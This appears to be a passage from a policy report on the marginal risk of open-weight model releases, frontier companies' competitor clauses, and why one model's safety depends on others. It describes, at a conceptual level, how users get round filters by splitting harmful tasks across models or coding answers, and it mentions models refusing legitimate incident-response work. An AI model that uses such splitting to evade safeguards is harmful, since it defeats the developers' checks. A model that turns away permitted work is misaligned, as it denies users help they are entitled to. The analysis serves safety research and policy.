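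A company can share a jailbreak without revealing much about any user. When someone splits a harmful task between two companies' models, it is harder to know what to share, because neither company may have reason to suspect the part it sees. To find the connection, they might have to compare large numbers of ordinary customers' questions, which would seriously intrude on those customers' privacy.

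Sharing only the details of suspicious accounts would be less intrusive, but it would also spread false alarms. In the example with one million users, a shared list of everyone flagged would contain about 111 innocent people for each attacker. If every company in the scheme acted on the list, those people could lose access to all the leading hosted models at once. Both they and the attackers could still use open-weight models.

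Companies that host open-weight models for others could usefully share signs of misuse, since they see the requests, including those from the malware found in Ukraine. When an attacker runs a model on their own machine, no company sees the requests, so none has signs of misuse to share.

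## Measuring the risk that one release adds

Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer, so the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the danger before publishing the weights. The danger depends partly on what people can already do with other models. If a new model only helps with things that an older one does just as well, withholding it prevents little. What a release adds to the existing risk is its marginal risk:

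marginal risk of m = R(M with m) − R(M)

M is the set of models and tools already available, m is the new release, and R is the risk of a particular harm, such as the chance of a serious attack within a year. If that chance is 5% without the release and 6% with it, the marginal risk is 1 percentage point. Misuse uplift, used in the task-splitting experiments, measures only how often an attempt succeeds, while R also depends on how many people try and how much damage they do.

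A release can add more risk for some tasks than for others. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, the improved C lowered the safety floor only for tasks of difficulty 65 to 82, so all its marginal risk comes from those tasks. The size of that risk depends on how many people would pay $50 for such a task but not the earlier price.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for assessing the risk that an open-weight model adds. The assessor first describes the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk the open model adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

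Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to earlier research and found that people disagreed about misuse partly because they looked at different steps and made different assumptions. They judged the research of the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models have changed a great deal since then, but Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists.

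### Four choices that change the answer

An assessor has to choose a baseline, an actor, a task and a period before the formula means anything.

A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) offers two baselines, closed models and the technology that existed before. The closed-model baseline can mean two things. GLM-5.3 was almost as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, so it added little to what the best closed models could do, but it added a lot to what a criminal could get, because only approved partners could use Mythos Preview. For misuse, the baseline should include closed models as people can actually use them, with their filters, account checks and prices.

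The risk that a release adds depends on who uses the model, because people start with different resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with about as much expertise and computing power as an AI developer. A new open-weight model may add nothing to what the best-resourced group can do, since they could have built something similar, but it may add a great deal to what ordinary users can do once somebody else has removed its refusals.

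The risk a release adds should be measured separately for each task. A model can add no risk in biology and a lot in hacking, and an average of the two would understate the risk in hacking.

The period over which to measure the added risk is the hardest to choose. Suppose a release adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an attack over a full year, spread evenly, and a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model after four months. On one view, the release adds only 1 point, since people would have had the rival's model for the other eight months anyway. But if each developer treats the other's release as certain, both will conclude that they add almost no risk, even though the two releases together increase it.

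### Ten small increases

Suppose a rule says that no release may raise the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. Ten models are released in turn, and each adds 1 point. Each one passes because assessors compare it with the models already available, including the earlier releases. Together, the ten releases raise the chance of an attack from 5% to 15%, even though everyone followed the rule correctly.

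A single developer could do the same thing on purpose, by splitting a 6-point increase that would fail into three releases that add 2 points each and would pass. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly guards against this. Google compares a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, which isn't necessarily the version just before it. Small improvements then add up until they trigger another assessment. But this only works for Google's own models, and most of the ten releases in the example could come from other companies.

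The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Tse and colleagues repeat this warning and advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold for release.

However, they also recommend only light evaluation for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier advances, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 may soon count as well below it, but would remain just as useful for attacking software that nobody has updated.

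### Two models that are harmful only together

The order of release can also distort the result. For example, an attack might require both a strong model X, which does the difficult, harmless-looking part, and a weak model Y, which does the openly harmful part.

| Models available | Added risk in total |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| X only | 0 points |
| Y only | 0 points |
| X and Y | 10 points |

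Whichever of X and Y comes out first has a marginal risk of zero, and the other is counted as adding all 10 points. The models and the final risk are the same in either order.

The first developer's assessment is correct on the day of release and becomes wrong when the other model appears. The developer can still change the safeguards if the first model is hosted, but can do little except warn people if it is an open-weight model.

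The reverse problem arises when either model can do the whole attack alone. The first release then adds 10 points and the second adds none. Once both are out, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk.

### A fixed date, a cap or a share

One remedy for the ten small increases is to measure every release against the same past date. If that date is before all ten, the third release brings the total increase to 3 points and fails the 2-point test.

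Companies already do something similar when they define which abilities count as dangerous. Google defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can replace the rare specialists a weapons programme would otherwise need, and suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic outcomes that people couldn't bring about without general-purpose AI. Under definitions like these, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous when a competitor's model has it too.

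Meta's framework also uses a moving baseline. The comparison group in its trials of how much a model helps people may have access to existing AI models. If last year's model already gives most of the help that this year's does, the measured gain will be small.

A fixed date has drawbacks as a baseline. In the example, the tenth developer would fail because of nine other models, and stopping its release would prevent only 1 point of the 10. Conditions at the fixed date also become harder to reconstruct as people get used to working with AI and defenders change their methods. The present is a better baseline for judging how much risk refusing a release would prevent, though a fixed date works well for judging how much risk has built up.

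Another remedy is to cap the total risk that releases add. With a cap of 5 points, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail, even though it adds no more risk than the first. Companies would have a reason to release early, before others used up the allowance. Somebody would also have to add up the risk across companies and countries and have the power to refuse a release, which would require binding law.

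The total increase in risk from several releases can be easier to detect than the increase from any one of them. Suppose ten releases each add 1 point of risk, and the estimate for each is typically wrong by 1 point. An assessor can hardly tell a 1-point increase from none. But if the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the sum is √10 ≈ 3.2 points, compared with a true total of 10. This fails if all the assessors overlook the same kind of attack, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling.

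An assessor can handle the case of X and Y by splitting the increase between them. Each model's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of release. X adds 0 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 5, and so is Y's. Game theorists call this share the Shapley value. It doesn't depend on which model happened to come out first, but X's share may rise from 0 to 5 because another company later released Y. The method doesn't help with the ten small increases, because each of those releases adds 1 point in any order.

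### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI published a marginal risk assessment in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses to see how capable an attacker could make it. They trained it with web access on tasks related to creating biological threats, and as a coding agent on hacking puzzles.

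They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

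The two comparisons measure different things. gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which put it below a threshold that doesn't depend on what other developers have released. But it may not have added less risk than o3. OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and ban them, so a weaker model without those safeguards could still be more useful to a criminal.

The comparison with open-weight models is closer to the formula for marginal risk. Its baseline was the models available in August 2025, and each of the ten releases in the earlier example would also be rated "slightly more capable than what is already out." Both comparisons measured ability on tests, and neither could establish how many people would misuse the model or what harm they would do.

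OpenAI's summary of the study describes comparisons between individual models. A test of combinations would add another comparison, in which the new model and the best earlier open-weight model each get help from the same hosted model. The success rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Open-weight model | Alone | With the hosted model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 20% | 30% |
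| New model | 22% | 45% |

The new model adds 2 points alone but 15 with help, because it is better at asking questions and using the answers. There is a hint of this with real models in the Microsoft experiments on splitting tasks, where two open-weight models that did equally well alone didn't benefit equally from GPT-5.5's help.

Meta says it "may additionally explore how risks may materialize in combination with other models", which leaves it free not to run this kind of test. A test before release also can't include hosted models that don't exist yet, so someone would have to repeat it as new ones come out. By then, the developer of an open-weight model could do little about a bad result, but the developer of the hosted model could still adjust its safeguards.

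### What four companies do about a less careful competitor

A competitor's release can change the marginal risk of a company's own model, and some companies have written down how they might respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, the current versions of Google's and Meta's policies from April 2026, and Anthropic's from July 2026.

OpenAI may soon replace its version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new one was on the way. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, it still linked to the 2025 version.

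| Company | Operative words | What the company must also do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Confirm the competitor's release, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic | It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (of its recommendations for the whole industry) | Keep to its own company plans, explain any reliance on marginal risk, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
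| Google | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" (if similarly capable models have few safeguards) | Put the release through its ordinary risk review |
| Meta | No separate clause; the test is whether its model is "a material factor in a given outcome" | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment |

OpenAI's clause applies when another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Its conditions are the most explicit of the four, and they include a promise to share information that supports OpenAI's claim to be more protective than that developer. But even in ordinary decisions, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to that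 judgment, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release without any public announcement.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has instead separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, even if a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

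If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it has to publish a comparison with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. It also has to describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it contributes little of it, which should make it harder to overlook how the increases add up.

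Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks posed by a competitor's model, but the competitor can prevent them, and it could likewise call the risks from Anthropic's models unavoidable.

Anthropic's specific commitments about competitors mostly push towards more safety. If it has a significant lead in models that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards. No commitment covers a competitor that has such models but poor safeguards, which is the case most relevant to the least guarded model.

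Google's wording is the most permissive about deployment. Google may consider other companies' capabilities and safeguards as one factor when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on this factor or to stay more protective than the competitor. It also allows weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if similarly capable public models have weaker protection.

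Meta has moved away from judging its models' risk by comparison with competitors' models. In its first framework, from February 2025, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat. A model might not meet that test if a competitor's was equally capable. Since April 2026, the main test has been whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such a threat, which it can do even if another model would serve as well. Part of the definition of Meta's highest risk level still uses the older phrase.

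### Whether weaker competitors justify weaker safeguards

The case for such clauses is that safeguards burden users even when they no longer prevent any harm. Imagine a filter that blocks 50,000 harmless requests a month and stops ten attackers. A competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and nine of the ten attackers switch to it. The filter now prevents one case of misuse instead of ten but still blocks 50,000 harmless requests.

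Some of those requests may be important, as when Hugging Face asked US models to help investigate a break-in and they refused. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin estimates the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible for a long pause in development, but it is a weaker argument for removing a filter from a model already on sale, since keeping the filter doesn't stop anyone doing research.

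The main objection is that every company can point to another. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it was new. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first", and asks why anybody else should make a promise that Anthropic can't. His complaint is a little too sweeping, since Anthropic plans to keep some protections whatever other companies do, but it describes the incentive fairly.

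OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that three companies' safeguards score 90, 80 and 30 on some scale, and that the first two companies have clauses like OpenAI's. Both could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the third. The least guarded model would then set the level of safety partly because the other companies had lowered their safeguards on the assumption that it already did.

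The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition, and the clause doesn't set a baseline date. Several companies could each relax their safeguards a little, find that their own change made no meaningful difference, and together produce the kind of stacked increase that the International AI Safety Report warns about. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves its own.

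Companies don't always relax their safeguards when they have an excuse. GLM-5.3 came out in August with safeguards that were easy to bypass, and OpenAI still strengthened Astra's before release. But Astra was the more capable model, so GLM-5.3 gave OpenAI little reason to think Astra's safeguards had become useless.

A company should be cautious about using such a clause, for two reasons. Some people give up after a refusal instead of looking for another model, so a safeguard can prevent harm even when an easier route exists. A competitor's weakly guarded model can also make a strong model's safeguards more valuable. X can't carry out the attack alone, so X's safeguards against it prevent nothing until Y comes out. Once Y is available, refusing to do X's part would prevent all 10 points of added risk.

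A company that relaxed X's safeguards because Y's were weaker would do so just when X's safeguards had become useful. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out, but OpenAI would notice the problem only if it tested its own model together with the competitor's.

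## Whether a single model can be called safe

Before deciding that it could release Astra, OpenAI tested the model, its safeguards and the harm that someone could do by getting past them. Most developers do much the same. Several researchers argue that such tests can't establish that a model is safe, because its safety also depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and which other models they have access to.

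### What a model can't know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about misuse cannot be answered by looking at the model alone. Their example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. An honest colleague might send exactly the same email, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

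They make the same point about biology and disinformation. In biology, most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about bioengineering in general. On disinformation, they cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could have a model that never stated a falsehood summarise real news stories accurately, then add the misleading framing.

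Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception too, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is a worthwhile trade-off. A developer can apparently make a model safe against a particular misuse by having it refuse every legitimate request that looks the same. This wouldn't work for email, because the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

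Their essay is from March 2024, when people mostly used models to write text. A model that now carries out a whole break-in as an agent has far more context than one that writes a single email. But the user still decides how much context to give it, which is why splitting tasks still works on recent models.

A developer can also get the missing context from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who the user is, for example through their employer or university, which is harder to fake than a cover story in a prompt. This partly answers the objection for hosted models, but the model still can't be called safe on its own, because its safety depends on the identity check.

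*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier AI, however, typically assesses the model before anyone has chosen a context.

### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat filtering as a computer security problem. They describe a filter as a rule that sorts texts into permitted and forbidden, and ask what a clever user could still do if the filter applied that rule perfectly.

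One way around a filter is to ask for permitted pieces in separate conversations and put them together. In their notation, a forbidden text w is S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way the pieces fit together. The filter checks each piece but not S. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that may give only two answers. A user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and have the model spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 16,000 requests, so nobody would do this in practice, but it shows how little a filter has to let through for a user to obtain a forbidden text.

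The attack assumes that the user knows S, which Glukhov and colleagues admit can be a strong assumption. Any model will write the letters of the alphabet, but a user can arrange them into a forbidden text only if they already know the text. Splitting helps when most of the knowledge is in the pieces rather than in the plan for combining them.

They also prove a stricter result about coded answers, which needs three assumptions:

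- the model can follow any instruction to rewrite its answer in a code
- the user may know how to decode the answer, and the filter doesn't know the code
- a coded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden if the user can decode it

Under these assumptions, even a soup recipe could be a forbidden text in encoded form. A filter that checks only answers and has to rule this out must therefore block everything or allow everything.

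A real filter can block whatever is probably harmful without ruling out every possible code, and it can read the request, which may contain the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that check requests and answers together. The result also assumes that models follow complicated instructions correctly. Models in 2023 made mistakes with such instructions, but the assumption has become more realistic since. Neither limitation helps a filter stop the simpler attack that uses separate pieces, because the requests in that attack are harmless too.

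### How much a harmless answer gives away

If no single answer is forbidden, a developer needs some other way to measure the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how far the answers move the questioner's belief in the correct solution to a dangerous question:

leak = belief after × ln(belief after / belief before)

Someone who goes from 25% to 80% confidence in the right option has gained 0.80 × ln(3.2) ≈ 0.93. The formula multiplies by the final confidence because a move from 0.1% to 0.9% is much less worrying than a move from 10% to 90%, although both are ninefold increases.

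In one study, small open-weight models questioned a larger model through a filter. The study used biology and chemistry questions that the filter flagged when it saw them directly. In biology, harmless-looking subquestions leaked about twice as much information as a standard jailbreaking method (0.95 against 0.43 with one questioner, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another). They also set off the filter less often. The models are now very old, but the measure is still useful because it can count leaks across many answers together.

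Leakage is hard to measure for a single model because it depends on what the person asking already knows. Suppose the last digit of a lock's code is the sum of two random digits, ignoring any tens, so that 7 and 8 give 5. If a model reveals one of the two digits to someone who knows neither, that person still has a 10% chance of guessing the last digit of the code, so the leak is zero. If the person already has the other digit, the same answer raises the chance from 10% to 100%, and the leak is the natural log of that tenfold increase, ln(10) ≈ 2.3. The person may have learnt the other digit from another company's model, so the developer can't tell how much its own model gives away.

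Glukhov and colleagues show how a developer could guarantee a limit on how much a model leaks. The developer would work out the most that any answer could leak, then have the model return blank answers at random, often enough to keep the average leak within the limit. Suppose the developer allows a total leak of 1 over 20 questions, or 0.05 per question, and the worst answer would leak 0.5. The model could then answer only one question in ten. Students who asked the same questions would also get nine blanks out of ten. The researchers prove that any defence with such a guarantee must make the model less useful to honest users who want the same knowledge as the attackers.

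The guarantee depends on the developer knowing which questions are dangerous, what beliefs people might start with, and how many questions each person can ask. Adding up the leaks works only if the answers don't reinforce one another, as they do in the lock puzzle. An attacker with a second account gets another 20 questions. When a rival publishes a more knowledgeable model, people start with different beliefs, so the developer would have to recalculate the limit.

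### Two systems that pass and a pair that fails

In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026), Spera formalized this kind of failure as a theorem. He describes a system by its abilities and the rules for what those abilities make possible. To find everything the system can do, you apply the rules until they yield no new abilities. The system is safe if a forbidden ability never appears.

The smallest case that goes wrong needs only three abilities and one rule, which is that having both a and b gives f:

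| System | Abilities | Can it reach f? |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | No, because it lacks b |
| Second | b | No, because it lacks a |
| Both together | a and b | Yes |

Two AI systems can each correctly pass a safety test and still be unsafe together, because a harmful task may need one ability from each, just as a vault with two keyholes needs both keys. This couldn't happen if every task needed only one ability, because one of the two systems could already do anything the pair could do.

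For misuse, "has a" must mean that the model will supply a when asked. A strong model that answers harmless-looking technical questions has a, even if it always refuses f. The pairs of models that Jones and colleagues tested in 2024 came close to this pattern.

Spera says that logicians and security researchers have long known versions of the mathematics. He proves that such pairs can exist but doesn't show that they are common. He examined 900 records of AI systems using tools and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier steps at once. These were ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful tasks have this form, let alone how often a well-guarded model supplies one half and an unguarded model the other. An automatic rule also identified many of the cases, and a check on two further benchmarks was still pending.

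Real abilities also come in degrees. A weak model that occasionally gets the hard part right doesn't entirely lack the ability a, and it hardly needs a partner if it usually gets that part right. Many real cases are therefore less clear than the ones the theorem describes.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of approved systems can give the right answer for every pair, if a pair is approved whenever both systems are on the list. Suppose sender 1 only passes on the number 1, and sender 2 only passes on the number 2. Receiver 1 does something dangerous when it receives 1, and receiver 2 does when it receives 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a correct list must include all four. But that list also approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

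A tester who thought of sending receiver 1 the number 1 would have found the problem at once, but it is hard to know which messages other systems might send. Franco and Gershenson note that a monitor able to read everything in both systems would turn the pair back into an ordinary single system, though checking even one system can take impossibly long in the worst case. In practice, the systems may also belong to different companies. Despite their paper's title, they claim only that nobody can verify safety completely, not that nobody can build a safe agent.

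### How a verdict expires

Spera also proves that removing abilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. Adding abilities can therefore never make an unsafe set safe, though it can make a safe set unsafe. For a person who can use any model, the relevant set is every ability that the ecosystem will supply. Releasing a new model either enlarges that set or leaves it the same, because the person can always ignore the new model.

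A developer may be right in March that nobody can carry out a particular harmful task with its model's help. By June this may be wrong, even if the developer's model hasn't changed, because somebody else has released a model that can do the missing part. Some options for misuse can also disappear, since a company can withdraw a hosted model or repair its safeguards.

A model that was judged safe can become unsafe even if no new model is released. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists ways people can get more from an existing model: letting it compute for longer, connecting it to better software and tools, or giving it restricted data that its developer never had. In one example it cites, a new way of using extra computing power let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's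 o3-mini. Once someone publishes a method like that, anyone can use it on weights they downloaded long before.

Testing every combination of models is impractical. Twenty capable models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a twenty-first adds another 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Spera's result offers one shortcut. If a model is safe alongside the best available partner, it is also safe alongside any partner that is no better at anything. But it is hard to be sure that a partner is no better at anything, since models that do equally well alone can differ in how well they use help.

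### Don't new models help defenders too?

An attacker who can use more models has more options but won't necessarily do more harm. An attack on software needs an unrepaired flaw as well as the abilities that models supply. If defenders use a new model to find and repair the flaw, the attack stops working, however many models the attacker can use. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. Against phishing, they would rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well whoever wrote the email.

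This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every release makes the world more dangerous, but an old verdict on a model's safety can still change. Defences take time to reach the people who need them, and some harms have no equivalent of a software update. As Cullen O'Keefe argued in a May 2024 post on his blog, *Jural Networks*, widespread access to technologies that favour defence "can still increase risk".

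Suppose a release prevents break-ins at 100 companies that use the model to repair their software, and enables break-ins at 30 that don't. The release has done more good than harm. But an earlier verdict that some older model couldn't contribute to a break-in may now be false for those 30 companies. A developer needs to judge both whether a release is worthwhile overall and whether earlier verdicts still hold.

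Better defence means that verdicts on a model's safety can change in both directions. A model that was dangerous in April because it could exploit a common flaw may be much less dangerous in December, after nearly everyone has fixed the flaw. A developer that reviews its verdicts may find that it can relax some safeguards as well as tighten others.

### What a test of one model can settle

Tests of single models are still useful because they can show that a model is dangerous. If a model can do f by itself, so can every group that includes it, so the finding holds whatever other models exist, at least while the world's defences stay the same. Whether a model that passes is safe depends on the other models.

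Inability is partly testable too. If testers fine-tune a model, give it good tools and still can't get *a* out of it, that is evidence it won't supply *a* to anyone else, whichever partner they use. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. They say developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, which a test can answer.

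There is also a practical reason to hold each developer responsible for its own model. A developer can retrain that model, change its filters or decide not to publish it, but it can do none of this to a competitor's. *AI safety is not a model property* itself says that the belief it rejects is convenient because it makes clear who is accountable. Without that belief, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy". If a harm came from five companies' models, each company could blame the other four. A duty to test and guard one's own model at least falls on a specific company.

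In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, O'Keefe says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or in how people deploy it. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models and training them to refuse isn't useless.

Better safeguards on one model still make misuse more expensive whenever the cheapest route uses that model, alone or with one other. If the only way to do task f costs $50 for an unguarded model's help and $20 to get component a from a strong model, the minimum cost is $70. Safeguards that raise the $20 to $5,000 raise the minimum to $5,050. Until someone publishes another source of component a, those safeguards are worth as much as they would be if the strong model could do the whole task.

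### Verdicts with a date and a list

A more honest verdict on a model's safety would state its conditions. A developer could say that on a given date, a person with certain skills, money and time could not do a certain harmful task with the model and any of the other models on a list. Similarly, a self-driving car can be called safe on certain roads in certain weather. Both claims are useful only if somebody notices when the conditions no longer hold.

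Tests of whether a model is safe should include other models that a misuser could combine with it. A developer could pair its model with the most capable unguarded models available and measure how much its model adds to what a misuser can do with them. It should choose these partners separately for each subject, because the best one for hacking may be poor at chemistry. A human expert could also stand in for a partner model that doesn't exist yet. If the new model adds little even with the expert's help, a verdict that it is safe is likely to last. This testing matters most before a developer publishes the model's weights.

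The developer needs triggers for repeating the assessment. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch benchmarks and public sites for new methods, and reassess models already in use. A trigger could be an open-weight model that beats every partner on the list, a new tool that gets much more out of existing models, a large fall in price, or the passing of six months. Developers should set the triggers in advance, because a company whose model is selling well has little reason to look for new risks.

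Some problems show up only in a finished product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone wouldn't have revealed the error. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) adds that when several models deliberate in turn, changing their order can dramatically change the outcome.

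Neumann and Singh therefore want audits that follow a request through the whole chain, in addition to tests of the model. Such audits are difficult because each company usually sees and controls only its own part. Goemans and colleagues would give some of the responsibility to companies that build much more capable products on somebody else's model. This would benefit Google DeepMind, where most of these researchers work, but they also say that tests of the model should continue.

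Franco and Gershenson look for a single number that could replace "safe", such as the chance of a dangerous action per step or the difficulty of finding an input that triggers one. They conclude that their candidates either require a great deal of computation or are easy to cheat. For now, a statement about a particular task, with a date, is probably more practical.

### The case of Quill

Suppose a hypothetical hosted model called Quill is very good at reading old handwriting. It could do minor harm by spoiling treasure hunts in which players use old letters and a map to locate a prize. Quill refuses to solve hunts but will read anybody's letters, because archivists and family historians need that every day.

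Quill's developer sets a limit. For a player with $100 and a weekend, Quill may raise the share of hunts solved by no more than 5 percentage points. On 1 March, it pairs Quill with the two best open-weight models for maps, Atlas 1 and Birch, and tries 1,000 practice hunts with each arrangement:

| Partner | Solved alone | Solved with Quill | Added by Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 1 | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
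| Birch | 6% | 7% | 1 point |

The margin of error for each difference is about 2 points, so both results are within the limit. (With only 100 hunts, the margin for Atlas 1 would have been about 6 points, and the test would have been inconclusive.) The developer then has map experts take the partner's place. They solve 9% of the hunts without Quill and 58% with it. The developer therefore concludes that Quill is within the limit on 1 March with Atlas 1 or Birch, but probably won't be once a good map model appears. It promises to test again by 1 September, or sooner if an open-weight model beats Atlas 1 by 10 points on a public map benchmark.

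Atlas 2 comes out on 10 June and beats Atlas 1 by 15 points. In the new test, it solves 10% of the hunts alone and 41% with Quill. Quill now adds 31 points, so the March verdict no longer holds, even though Quill has not changed. Atlas 2 passed its developer's test because the developer allows it to solve up to 15% of hunts and tested it only by itself.

Quill's developer could refuse letters that look as if they come from a hunt, but it would turn away many archivists. It would be better for the hunts' organisers to write clues that players can check only on the spot. In August, the developer repeats the test with the new kind of hunt. Atlas 2 solves 3% alone and 5% with Quill, and the developer issues a newly dated verdict with Atlas 2 on the list. The verdict doesn't cover anyone who still runs an old-style hunt.

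A tour company that builds an app using both Quill and Atlas 2 can see the letters and the map together, so it can stop the app from revealing a prize without making either model refuse ordinary requests. When a player downloads Atlas 2 and uses Quill through its website, there is no company in between to do this.

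## Rules and standards that raise the minimum

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety to a stable climate. Economists call such things public goods because nobody can be excluded from them and one person's benefit doesn't leave less for others. Companies may invest too little in AI safety because they pay the full cost of their own measures but benefit from other companies' measures for free. How tempted they are to underinvest depends partly on how their separate efforts combine.

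### Total effort and least effort

Economists used to assume that public goods depended only on the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added goods that depend on the smallest contribution and goods that depend on the largest. Suppose the families of a town build a wall together. If attackers have to batter down the whole wall, the town's safety depends on the families' total effort, but if they can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the family that built that stretch.

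Two AI developers, A and B, can each pay 4 for strong safeguards. In the total-effort version, each developer's safeguards are worth 3 to A and 3 to B. In the least-effort version, safeguards are worth 6 to each developer if both have them, and nothing if only one does. (The numbers are invented.) After costs, the developers end up with:

| Who pays for strong safeguards | Total effort | Least effort |
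|---|---|---|
| Both | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| Only A | A: −1, B: 3 | A: −4, B: 0 |
| Neither | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

In the least-effort column, if B leaves the work to A, A gets nothing for its money, but B also loses, getting 0 instead of 2. In the total-effort column, B would get 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to free ride. This is why Hirshleifer expected less underinvestment in least-effort goods than in ordinary ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

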